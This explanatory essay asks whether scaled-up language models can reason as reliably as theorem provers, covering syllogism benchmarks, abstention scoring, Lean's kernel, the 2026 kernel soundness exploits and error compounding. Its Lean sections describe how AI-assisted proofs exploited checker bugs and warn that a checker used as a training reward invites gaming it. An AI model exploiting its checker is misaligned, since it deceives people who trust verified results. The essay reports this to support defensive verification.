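# Can a scaled-up language model reason as reliably as a theorem prover, and could it be trusted?

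## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A theorem prover is software that finds or checks proofs by fixed rules of logic. Both can take premises and return a verdict on what follows from them, but they work and fail in different ways. Language models have improved as developers scaled them up, which roughly means making them larger and training them on more text and problems. The question is whether further scaling could make a model's logical errors as rare as a prover's, and whether people would then have good reason to trust the model's arguments as they trust a checked proof.

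### How a language model writes an argument

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling routine picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A setting called temperature controls how the routine picks. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

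A language model writes a page of argument by choosing several hundred tokens one after another, and nothing in that process requires each line to follow logically from the one before. When a line does follow, it is because the model has learned from many examples what tends to come after lines like those. This way of producing steps is called pattern completion.

Models reason better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, because each step becomes part of the text they use to produce the next one. Developers also train models by reward, giving them problems whose answers a program can check and then raising the probability of the token sequences that led to correct answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a study of this kind of training, shows a typical format in which the model is prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another.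 The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer receives the same reward as a good one.

### What a theorem prover does

Leonardo de Moura launched the prover Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes finding a proof from checking one. An automated prover takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a route from the axioms to the conjecture. An interactive prover, or proof assistant, checks a proof that somebody else has supplied and requires a justification for every step, all the way down to the axioms. Lean is mainly an interactive prover, though it has search tools built in, and a small component called the kernel makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof.

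According to the textbook, automated systems favor power and speed, often giving up guaranteed soundness, and they can have bugs. Proof assistants require far more work from the user, but most produce a complete "proof object" that an independent program can recheck.

The notation Γ ⊢ C means that a system can prove C from the premises Γ, and Γ ⊨ C means that C is true in every possible situation in which all of Γ is true. A system is sound if Γ ⊨ C whenever Γ ⊢ C, so it never proves a false conclusion from true premises. It is complete if it can prove C from Γ whenever Γ ⊨ C.

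Soundness and completeness don't imply each other. A program that rejects every proof is sound but useless, and one that accepts everything is complete. First-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some" in which many automated provers work, has proof systems with both properties. Completeness guarantees that every valid statement has a proof, but finding it may take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

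### One syllogism, two ways to fail

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) includes this argument: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because needing water doesn't make something a flower. Replacing "roses" with "mice" leaves both premises true and makes the conclusion false.

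An automated prover would typically use refutation, which means it adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Here, it adds that some object is a rose and not a flower. From "roses need water" it derives that the object needs water. Nothing new follows after that, and there is no contradiction. The prover therefore reports that the premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

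A standard vocabulary for such reports is the *SZS Ontology* from TPTP, a public library of test problems for provers. "Theorem" means that the conjecture is true in every situation that satisfies the axioms. The result for the roses is "CounterSatisfiable", which a prover can reach because a syllogism is small enough for the search to end. On harder problems the search may never end, and the prover then reports "Timeout", or "GaveUp" if it stopped because its search method was incomplete. A sound prover can fail to prove a conjecture in any of these ways without asserting anything false. The vocabulary also includes "Incorrect", for software that gave a wrong answer, so its maintainers evidently don't assume that every prover is sound.

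A language model processes the same three lines differently. Its training text overwhelmingly supports the claim that roses are flowers, which can make "valid" the most probable answer whatever the logic. Psychologists call the same tendency in people belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found it in language models, including one in which models favored plausible conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

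Poddar and colleagues measured how much plausibility affects models' judgments of logic. They gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models, using four prompt styles and three temperatures, and compared accuracy when logic and plausibility agree with accuracy when they conflict. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, was right on 82.0% of the cases where they agree and 35.2% of the cases where they conflict, which is worse than guessing at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100.0% and 99.2% on the same two groups.

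The best models' errors look a lot like those of a sound but incomplete prover. Four of the 14 models had a precision of 100%, meaning that every argument they called valid was valid. Each had 1,008 chances to accept an invalid argument (84 invalid syllogisms in 12 configurations) and never did, though at the higher temperatures a verdict was a majority vote over up to ten samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes, about eight in 912, were all rejections of valid arguments.

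A model's rejection differs from a prover's failure to find a proof. The prover can report that it has no result, but the models had to answer "correct" or "incorrect", so each wrong rejection was a false statement about logic. High precision is also easy to achieve if a model rejects nearly everything. A "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next reached 99.2% precision while recognising only 42.8% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, recognised 93.1% of the valid ones, but only 61.0% of its "valid" verdicts were right.

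### Allowing "I don't know"

A model that may decline to answer is a fairer match for a prover that may time out. Whether it learns to decline depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and "I don't know" earns 0, which is the scheme in *Honesty over Accuracy*. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, and that beats abstaining only when

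p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50% confidence, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. A designer who wants answers only at 99.9% confidence needs a penalty of 999. With λ = 0, as in an ordinary exam, answering is worthwhile with any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that when graders mark every response right or wrong and count an abstention as wrong, abstaining is never the best strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about how the field tests models. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used tests, have no "I don't know" option.

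Training can change this to some extent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to the usual reward for correct answers. Moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong responses without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

A prover and a model still abstain on different grounds. A prover gives no answer when it has not found a proof, which requires no estimate of its own reliability. A model's abstention depends on an estimate of p, which can be wrong in the same places as the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers need not come from random guessing and that confident answers need not be correct; a model may be repeating a common misconception. A high threshold filters out guesses but not the errors that the model rates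 as near-certain.

### What would count as a match

"As reliable as a theorem prover" can mean having a false-assertion rate as low as a prover's, matching its coverage (the share of questions that get a correct answer), or both.

A system can do very well on coverage or on avoiding false assertions without doing well on the other. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, a prover settles 300, times out on 700 and asserts nothing false. One model answers all 1,000 and gets 20 wrong. A second model answers 600, gets one wrong and declines the rest. Both models cover far more problems than the prover, but both make false assertions. A third model that replies "I don't know" to every problem asserts nothing false, but it also settles nothing. An error rate therefore means little without the number of questions left unanswered. Coverage is also where provers are weakest, because someone must write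 each question in a prover's formal language before it can start, while a model accepts ordinary prose.

Alan Turing (1947) described this trade-off before either kind of machine existed, in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk on electronic computing to the London Mathematical Society. People still quote his remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He explained that for certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built for the job must sometimes fail to answer, unless it is allowed to give "occasional wrong answers", as human mathematicians do when they try out new methods.

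The theorems rule out a machine that always answers and never errs on formulas of every length. This is narrower than Turing's remark suggests out of context, where it sounds as if every intelligent machine must make mistakes. The theorems allow a machine that never errs but sometimes gives no answer, and Turing added that they don't determine how intelligent a machine could be if it isn't claimed to be infallible. They also don't set a minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask.

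### Equal rates and equal trust

Even if a model matched a prover's rate of false assertions with good coverage, whether people should trust the two equally would be a separate question.

The philosopher David Hume described a version of this problem in human reasoning in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He granted that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but noted that fallible minds have to apply them. Anyone who works through a proof must therefore also judge how often such work has turned out right before, and in this way "all knowledge degenerates into probability". As evidence, Hume observed that a mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and more confident still when his friends approve. Similarly, merchants set out long accounts in a way that gives more security than the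 bookkeeper's skill alone.

Hume took the argument further. The second judgement is fallible too, so it needs a third, and each new doubt reduces confidence until no belief remains. He added that nobody has ever sincerely held this opinion. But confidence can stay high through repeated checks, provided the later doubts really are smaller. If the first doubt is 1% and each later one is a tenth the size of the one before, confidence is 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 and so on, which settles near 0.989.

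A theorem prover removes human mistakes from the individual steps of a proof. But fallible people wrote the program and physical hardware runs it, so on Hume's view even a checked proof is only probably correct. Provers and language models differ in the grounds they give for that probability. People can examine a prover's rules, and the program that applies them, before it has checked anything. With a language model, they mostly have its record on the questions it has been given so far, and some philosophers argue that no record of that kind could be enough. Two machines could therefore make the same number of errors on the same test and still give different grounds for expecting the next answer to be right.

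### The opening positions

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), the computer scientist Vaishak Belle and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and argue for joining neural networks to explicit symbolic reasoning. Neural networks compute probabilities over possible outputs, they note, so a network can produce an output that breaks a constraint it was supposed to respect. They also think that models may do well on familiar tasks but make mistakes on slight variations, whereas changing names or symbols does not affect a logical inference. They conclude that a solver separate from the language model is "unavoidable", and they call the combined approach likely necessary but not sufficient by itself. In an earlier post, *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, Marcus traces the core of this view to his own work of 1998 and 2001.

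*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a research competition on syllogisms, is a small example of the approach. Its language model, Qwen 3 4B, judged syllogisms poorly, and their content easily biased its judgments. The model became useful when it instead translated each argument into logical formulas for a first-order prover to judge.

The opposing camp expects scale and training to close the gap without a separate solver. On this view, a network that has learned the patterns of valid argument well enough will apply them as dependably as explicit rules, and the brittleness Marcus describes is a problem of weaker models. Results on syllogisms give this view some support. Poddar and colleagues rewrote their syllogisms with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", which doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict on both versions only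 75.6% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99.2% of the time. But larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B got 99.5% of the syllogisms right, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B got 69.8%. These results also cover only syllogisms, which are among the shortest arguments.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as the model. In AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes proofs and Lean verifies them. Belle and Marcus classify it as neuro-symbolic, along with models that run code to get their answers. A success by such a system is evidence for combining a model with symbolic tools, so the claim that scale is enough has to rest on what a model does without them.

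## How a theorem prover earns its reliability, and how it has failed

Lean's kernel makes the final check of every proof, so the design can allow for mistakes in all the software that helps people build one. For years people found very few bugs that could make the kernel accept a false theorem, but in the summer of 2026 they found several with the help of AI.

### One proof, from file to library

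The argument about roses becomes valid with a small change: all flowers need water; roses are flowers; therefore roses need water. Once earlier lines have introduced the three properties, the theorem and its proof look like this in Lean:

```
theorem roses_need_water
    (h1 : ∀ x, Flower x → NeedsWater x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Rose x → Flower x) :
    ∀ x, Rose x → NeedsWater x :=
  fun x r => h1 x (h2 x r)
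```

The premises are h1 and h2. The next line states the conclusion, that for every x, if x is a rose then x needs water, and the last line is the proof. In Lean's logic, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Every expression has a type. An expression that is a proof is called a proof term, and its type is the statement it proves, so checking a proof means working out the term's type.

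The kernel starts with an arbitrary object x and a proof r that x is a rose. The premise h2 turns a proof that an object is a rose into a proof that it is a flower, so "h2 x r" is a proof that x is a flower. The premise h1 turns a proof that an object is a flower into a proof that it needs water, so the whole expression is a proof that x needs water. The kernel checks that this matches the stated conclusion, then adds the theorem to its accepted results, which later proofs can cite.

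In the original, invalid argument, h2 is only the premise that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are flowers. The kernel now rejects the same proof term, because h1 requires a proof that x is a flower and the term supplies a proof that x needs water. Roses really are flowers, but that fact isn't among the premises, so the kernel can't use it.

People usually produce proof terms with tactics, which are commands that search for a term or assemble one, and rarely write them by hand. In slides about Lean, de Moura proves by induction that twice the sum of the numbers up to n equals n(n + 1). A few short commands rewrite the goal with library facts until both sides agree. A component called the elaborator turns such commands into a complete term. The elaborator is "untrusted by design", as de Moura wrote in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If it produces a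 bad term, the kernel should reject that term as it would a human's mistake.

The same goes for proofs written by AI, which have become far too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, as an example of the older way of working. That proof took people about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, has 13 million lines, which AI produced in 11 days. Anyone who believes the theorem because of the Lean proof is relying on the checker.

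### Protecting the kernel

There are two main ways to prevent code from bypassing the kernel. Robin Milner devised one of them in the 1970s for LCF, an early proof assistant. He designed a programming language, ML, in which a programmer can define an abstract type, meaning a kind of data that only a few chosen functions can create. In LCF that type is "theorem", and the chosen functions are the rules of inference. One function, for example, takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code can call these functions in any order, but the compiler rejects any program that would create a theorem another way. Once the system has a theorem, it can discard the steps that led to it.

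Lean instead keeps the steps by storing the proof term. This meets the de Bruijn criterion, that a system should produce proofs that a simple, independent program can check. That program can have a different author, use a different programming language and run on a different computer. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the proof assistant Automath in the 1960s. The drawback of storing proof terms is that they can take up an enormous amount of memory.

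### What still has to work

Both designs leave a trusted base, the things that must all be right for "checked" to mean "proved". The first is the logic. Lean uses the calculus of inductive constructions, a form of type theory. Type theory goes back to Bertrand Russell, who found a contradiction in early set theory and responded with a system in which the offending expressions are ungrammatical. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into this calculus, and a dialect of the calculus back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. Hales offers this as "some reassurance" to mathematicians who grew up with set theory. A contradiction in that dialect would also be a contradiction in the enlarged set theory, which would matter far more than a bug in Lean. But the translation covers only the logic, so a program that implements it could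 still have bugs.

A proof may also use axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A command in Lean lists the axioms that any theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any other axiom on the list is a reason to examine the proof more closely.

A theorem prover's reliability also depends on its kernel's code, the compiler that turned that code into machine instructions, and the runtime, which manages memory and handles large numbers. An experiment from April 2026 shows that a proof can hold while the software beneath it fails. Ten AI agents had written a compression program, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how a Claude agent then tried to break it with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no error in the code that the proofs covered, but it found a memory bug in Lean's runtime and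 a way to crash the program through a part that had no specification.

Hardware is in the trusted base too. A stray particle can flip a bit in memory and, in principle, turn a rejection into an acceptance. Running the check again, preferably on another machine, guards against such accidents, but not against a design fault shared by every copy of a chip, such as the division error that users found in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994.

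Finally, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. This is one reason Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Lean's website has advertised that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had found an exception. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. According to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), Lean also reported that the proof depended on no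 axioms, so the usual warning sign was missing.

The proof was worthless. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that by definition has no proof. Anything follows from False, so the same trick could have "proved" any statement.

The bug involved inductive types, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A definition can also be nested, as when each node of a tree holds a list of further trees. To handle a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type and checks that type. The auxiliary type omitted any parameter that no member used, so the kernel never checked the expression in that position. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and derive a contradiction.

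Nanoda did check that position, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had a different bug in how it handled expressions that extract one component from a larger structure. The disproof put a malformed expression where Lean's kernel didn't check, and the expression was of a kind that the old nanoda failed to detect as malformed. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

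The incident shows that a common argument for having two checkers doesn't apply when a person or program designs a single proof to exploit a flaw in each. The argument is that if each checker passed one bad proof in a million, at random and independently, both would pass the same bad proof once in a trillion.

De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for that day's update, warned that the exploit worked even with comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It advised users who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

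### Other bugs that summer

Kumar's bug was the second kernel bug that Lean's developers fixed in a week. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on July 22. Exploiting Hulin's bug required a malicious metaprogram, which is code that Lean runs in the same process as the kernel while processing a file. Such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, and comparator was not vulnerable to the bug.

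After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers use an AI that specialises in cybersecurity to search the kernel for soundness bugs. It found further programming mistakes, which the developers fixed in six sets of changes. An attacker could reach these bugs only through metaprogramming, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura described the search in a second postmortem, published on August 24.

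The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem, in Lean's runtime, while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes the fault, which was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If the piece is to start at an extremely large position, the function should return an empty text, as it does in Lean's logical definition, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. A proof could therefore use the logical definition to show that the result was empty and the compiled code to show that it wasn't. Ilunga used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

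Unlike the Collatz proof, this trick left a trace. A Lean proof can rely on the output of compiled code, but Lean then adds an axiom to the effect that the compiler is correct. That axiom appeared in the list of axioms for Ilunga's theorem, where a careful reader would have seen it. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining discrepancy between the two versions within five days.

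### Several kernels, and kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded by making it easier to run many checkers and by proving some of them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a "paranoid" mode that exports a finished proof and checks it with the official kernel and four others: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The mode also runs a copy of the official kernel with extra memory protection, which stops with an error when it detects corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

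Adding checkers helps less when they share code or ideas. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's project to verify a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the design. Carneiro's proof of correctness did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura expects that trying to finish it would have exposed the problem.

Breitner wanted a verified checker sooner. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his first attempt, a modified nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. For his next project, con-leche, Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof that it is consistent, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts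 has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which they all hold. "False" holds in no structure, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of it. The verified kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof still assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

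It also had to pass the official Lean kernel, the checker whose bugs had prompted the work, so a hidden kernel bug could in theory have let a faulty consistency proof through. The risk looks small, partly because other programs have repeated the check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 checkers, includes an export of con-leche as a test case, and nanoda and most of the others accept it.

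A proof about con-leche's source code also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that make it run. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron relies on Rust's compiler and runtime instead of Lean's, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both contain the same bug. Both programs still rely on the hardware working correctly.

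The new kernels leave more proofs undecided than the old ones. In the arena's results from late November, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche and con-ron each rejected 94 and declined to judge the other three. They also declined six of the 150 valid proofs. Con-leche already had prominent users by then, and people used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

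### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design made the problem more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after the fix, Paulson (2026) considers stored proofs unnecessary because Milner's abstract type already protects the kernel. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had passed, and the checker nanoda had just missed one. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that is towed everywhere on a trailer but doesn't work when the first car breaks down.

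Paulson also complains about the size of the kernel in systems with stored proofs, which tend to build in complicated features, such as nested inductive types, as basic rules. Isabelle starts from a few simple principles and constructs inductive types and recursive functions from them, outside the kernel. He admits that this is tedious, but a mistake in the construction should make a proof fail, whereas a mistake in the kernel can produce a false theorem. He says Isabelle has had some soundness bugs, but only a few. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had even fewer, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

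De Moura's defence is that the checker must be able to work alone. Somebody who wants to pass off a false proof can bypass Lean's normal tools by altering the computer's memory or writing Lean's compiled files directly. If Lean has stored the proof term, a kernel in a separate process can check it without running any of the attacker's code. A system that relies on an abstract type normally runs the untrusted code and the kernel in one process, so its security depends on the compiler and runtime keeping them apart. He also argues that independent checking still works, since the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs to succeed.

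Later evidence favours de Moura on the value of a second checker. Nanoda caught every bug that OpenAI's security model found, and the up-to-date version of Nanoda would have caught the Collatz proof. These cases came from a deliberate search, and no one had believed a false theorem because of them, so they aren't quite what Paulson asked for. But they show that a second checker can stop attacks that get past the first.

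Paulson's argument about size is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are partly acting on it. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, which should be easier to validate. Breitner has written a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for the result, much like the work Paulson recommends. De Moura and Breitner still disagree with Paulson about what went wrong in July. They regard the theory of nested types as sound and blame the code, while Paulson argues that code for such things shouldn't have been in the kernel at all.

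### Why a prover has no failure rate

A single figure, such as one false theorem per billion proofs, would give language models a clear target. Nobody can supply one.

A working kernel is deterministic, so it gives the same verdict on the same proof every time. A bug therefore creates a fixed set of invalid proofs that the kernel will always accept. The failure rate is the chance that a submitted proof belongs to that set, which depends on where the proofs come from. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, but counting the false ones, if there are any, would measure only how often people doing ordinary mathematics run into a kernel bug by accident. Test suites have a similar limitation. The official kernel's perfect score in the arena partly reflects past repairs, because its developers add tests for the exploits they have fixed.

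The July bug illustrates how much the source of a proof matters. In normal use, Lean's elaborator caught the malformed expression before it reached the kernel, so people could write honest proofs for years without triggering the bug. A program that searches for any proof the kernel will accept would fail on every false statement until it found the bug, after which it could prove anything. The danger is greatest when the checker's verdict is also the training reward, because training then encourages whatever the checker accepts.

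This is mostly a worry about the future. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked, and he describes the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. But people do ask models to exploit Lean, and the models are good at it. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura said of the Collatz exploit, in a comment Brossard quotes.

None of the kernel bugs described here was discovered because an ordinary theorem turned out to be false. A language model would have to match that record for proofs written in good faith. Kernel bugs are also repaired differently from a person's mistake in a long argument. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can recheck every stored proof with the new version, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail.

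## How a language model's errors arise and add up over a long argument

If a prover's kernel works correctly, it rejects every invalid step, so a proof of 13 million lines is as safe as a proof of ten. A language model has no such safeguard, so even if it rarely makes a mistake, a long argument gives it many chances to make one. How fast the risk grows with length depends on whether mistakes tend to cluster and whether anything corrects them.

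### Where a wrong step comes from

Some errors come from sampling. The calculation that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. If a model gives 99.9% to the token that continues a proof correctly and 0.1% to one that ruins it, sampling from those probabilities will ruin the proof at that point about once in a thousand runs. Setting the temperature to zero prevents this, but if the most probable token is wrong, the model will then make the same mistake nearly every time.

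That can happen when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that gave right answers in training but fails on the case at hand. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models lists of random equalities, such as a = b and b = c, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. A question's depth is the number of equalities in the shortest chain connecting the two variables. On problems with 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without written-out reasoning, was wrong about 4% of the time at depth 1, where the list includes the equality in question, 58% at depth 2 and about 85% at depth 3.

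Two variables connected by a chain are always equal, so the right answer in all these cases is "yes", and random guessing would be wrong only half the time. An error rate of 85% suggests that the model usually answered "no" unless the list contained the pair itself. Spelling out the rules of equality in the prompt made no real difference. Rewording the problem as one about connected points in a network reduced the errors, although the logic is identical.

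A model can also lose track of its own earlier results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when it answered directly, the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only add them.

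Finally, fluent prose can hide a missing step. Proofs written for people leave out many steps and use phrases such as "it follows that". *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) quotes the philosopher Yehuda Rav's observation that such phrases tell the reader that a conclusion follows but not why, so the reader has to work out the reason. A language model has learned these phrases from many correct proofs, and it can use them just as fluently when the conclusion doesn't follow.

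### The compounding formula

Let e be the step error rate, the probability that a single step is wrong, and suppose that it is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier. One step is right with probability 1 − e, and two steps are both right with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e). The probability that all n steps are right is therefore

(1 − e)^n.

If a model gets 99.9% of its steps right (e = 0.001), its chance of completing a 1,000-step argument (n = 1,000) without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. It would make at least one mistake in about 63% of such arguments. For a 99% chance of a flawless argument of that length, e has to be about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 steps.

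| Step error rate | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right | All of 10,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula also has a more hopeful side, which Sinha and colleagues emphasise. Solving it for n gives the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen probability of success s:

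n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

If errors are independent and e is the chance of an error at each step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when e is 1%, and about 693 when e is 0.1%. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a model finish tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

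Models that wrote out their reasoning first got much further on the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If the formula applies, GPT-5 made an error in about one step in 10,000. That rate is very good by the standards of most tests, but it would still spoil about 10% of arguments that are 1,000 steps long.

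### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that language models are the wrong design. One of his slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023 was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model produces each token from the tokens before it. He was still saying so in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

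LeCun explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Each new token has some probability of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance that the text stays within that set shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. He would prefer a system that first searches for a good complete answer in an abstract form, then puts it into words.

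He also said in the interview that independence between errors is "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it also requires the error rate to stay constant and the model never to recover from an error. Experiments give reason to doubt all three assumptions.

The error rate often rises as a task goes on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Models without written-out reasoning were less accurate at turn 100 when that share was larger, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a network trained to continue text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Length also reduced accuracy in smaller models, which did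 worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was right.

Error rates rise similarly on the equality problems for a model that does write out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-0528 was wrong on about 0.04% of questions at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. If every link in the chain carried the same independent risk, the rate at depth 7 would be about 0.09%. Part of the difficulty may be that the model first has to find the chain among the other equalities, which is harder when the chain is long. Newer reasoning models did better on the largest problems. Error rates peaked at about 1% for GPT-5-mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on, compared with 3.4% for R1.

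The formula is too optimistic in these cases, but it is too pessimistic when errors cluster. Suppose a model makes an average of one error per 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, 37% of its thousand-step arguments will be flawless. If instead one argument in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none, the average is the same but 90% are flawless. Self-conditioning produces such clusters because the first error makes others more likely. The later errors don't reduce the number of flawless arguments, though they may make a flawed one harder to repair. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a long argument will be right.

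### Harmless errors and repaired errors

Some wrong steps don't affect the result, but the Lean proofs that Zhou and Li (2026) studied in *SCOPE* are valid only if many whole numbers are right. They first had a small language model, with 135 million parameters, write complete proofs. It predicted about 96% of tokens correctly on examples like those in its training, yet none of its proofs for 218 test problems passed Lean's check.

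On 20 other problems, more like the training examples, the model got each number right about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers on average. The compounding formula predicts that 3.1% of such proofs will be valid. One of the 20 proofs was valid, which fits the prediction, but 20 proofs are too few to test it.

For a better test, Zhou and Li took 2,617 correct proofs and randomly changed some of their numbers. The formula predicted that 53.0% of the resulting proofs would pass, and 55.8% did. The difference arose because some proofs used a positive multiplier whose exact value didn't matter. All 25 proofs in which only such a multiplier changed still passed, while changing a coefficient or an exponent ruined the proof in all 432 cases. So n should count only the steps on which the conclusion depends. The test can't show whether a model's own errors are independent, because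 Zhou and Li inserted these errors independently.

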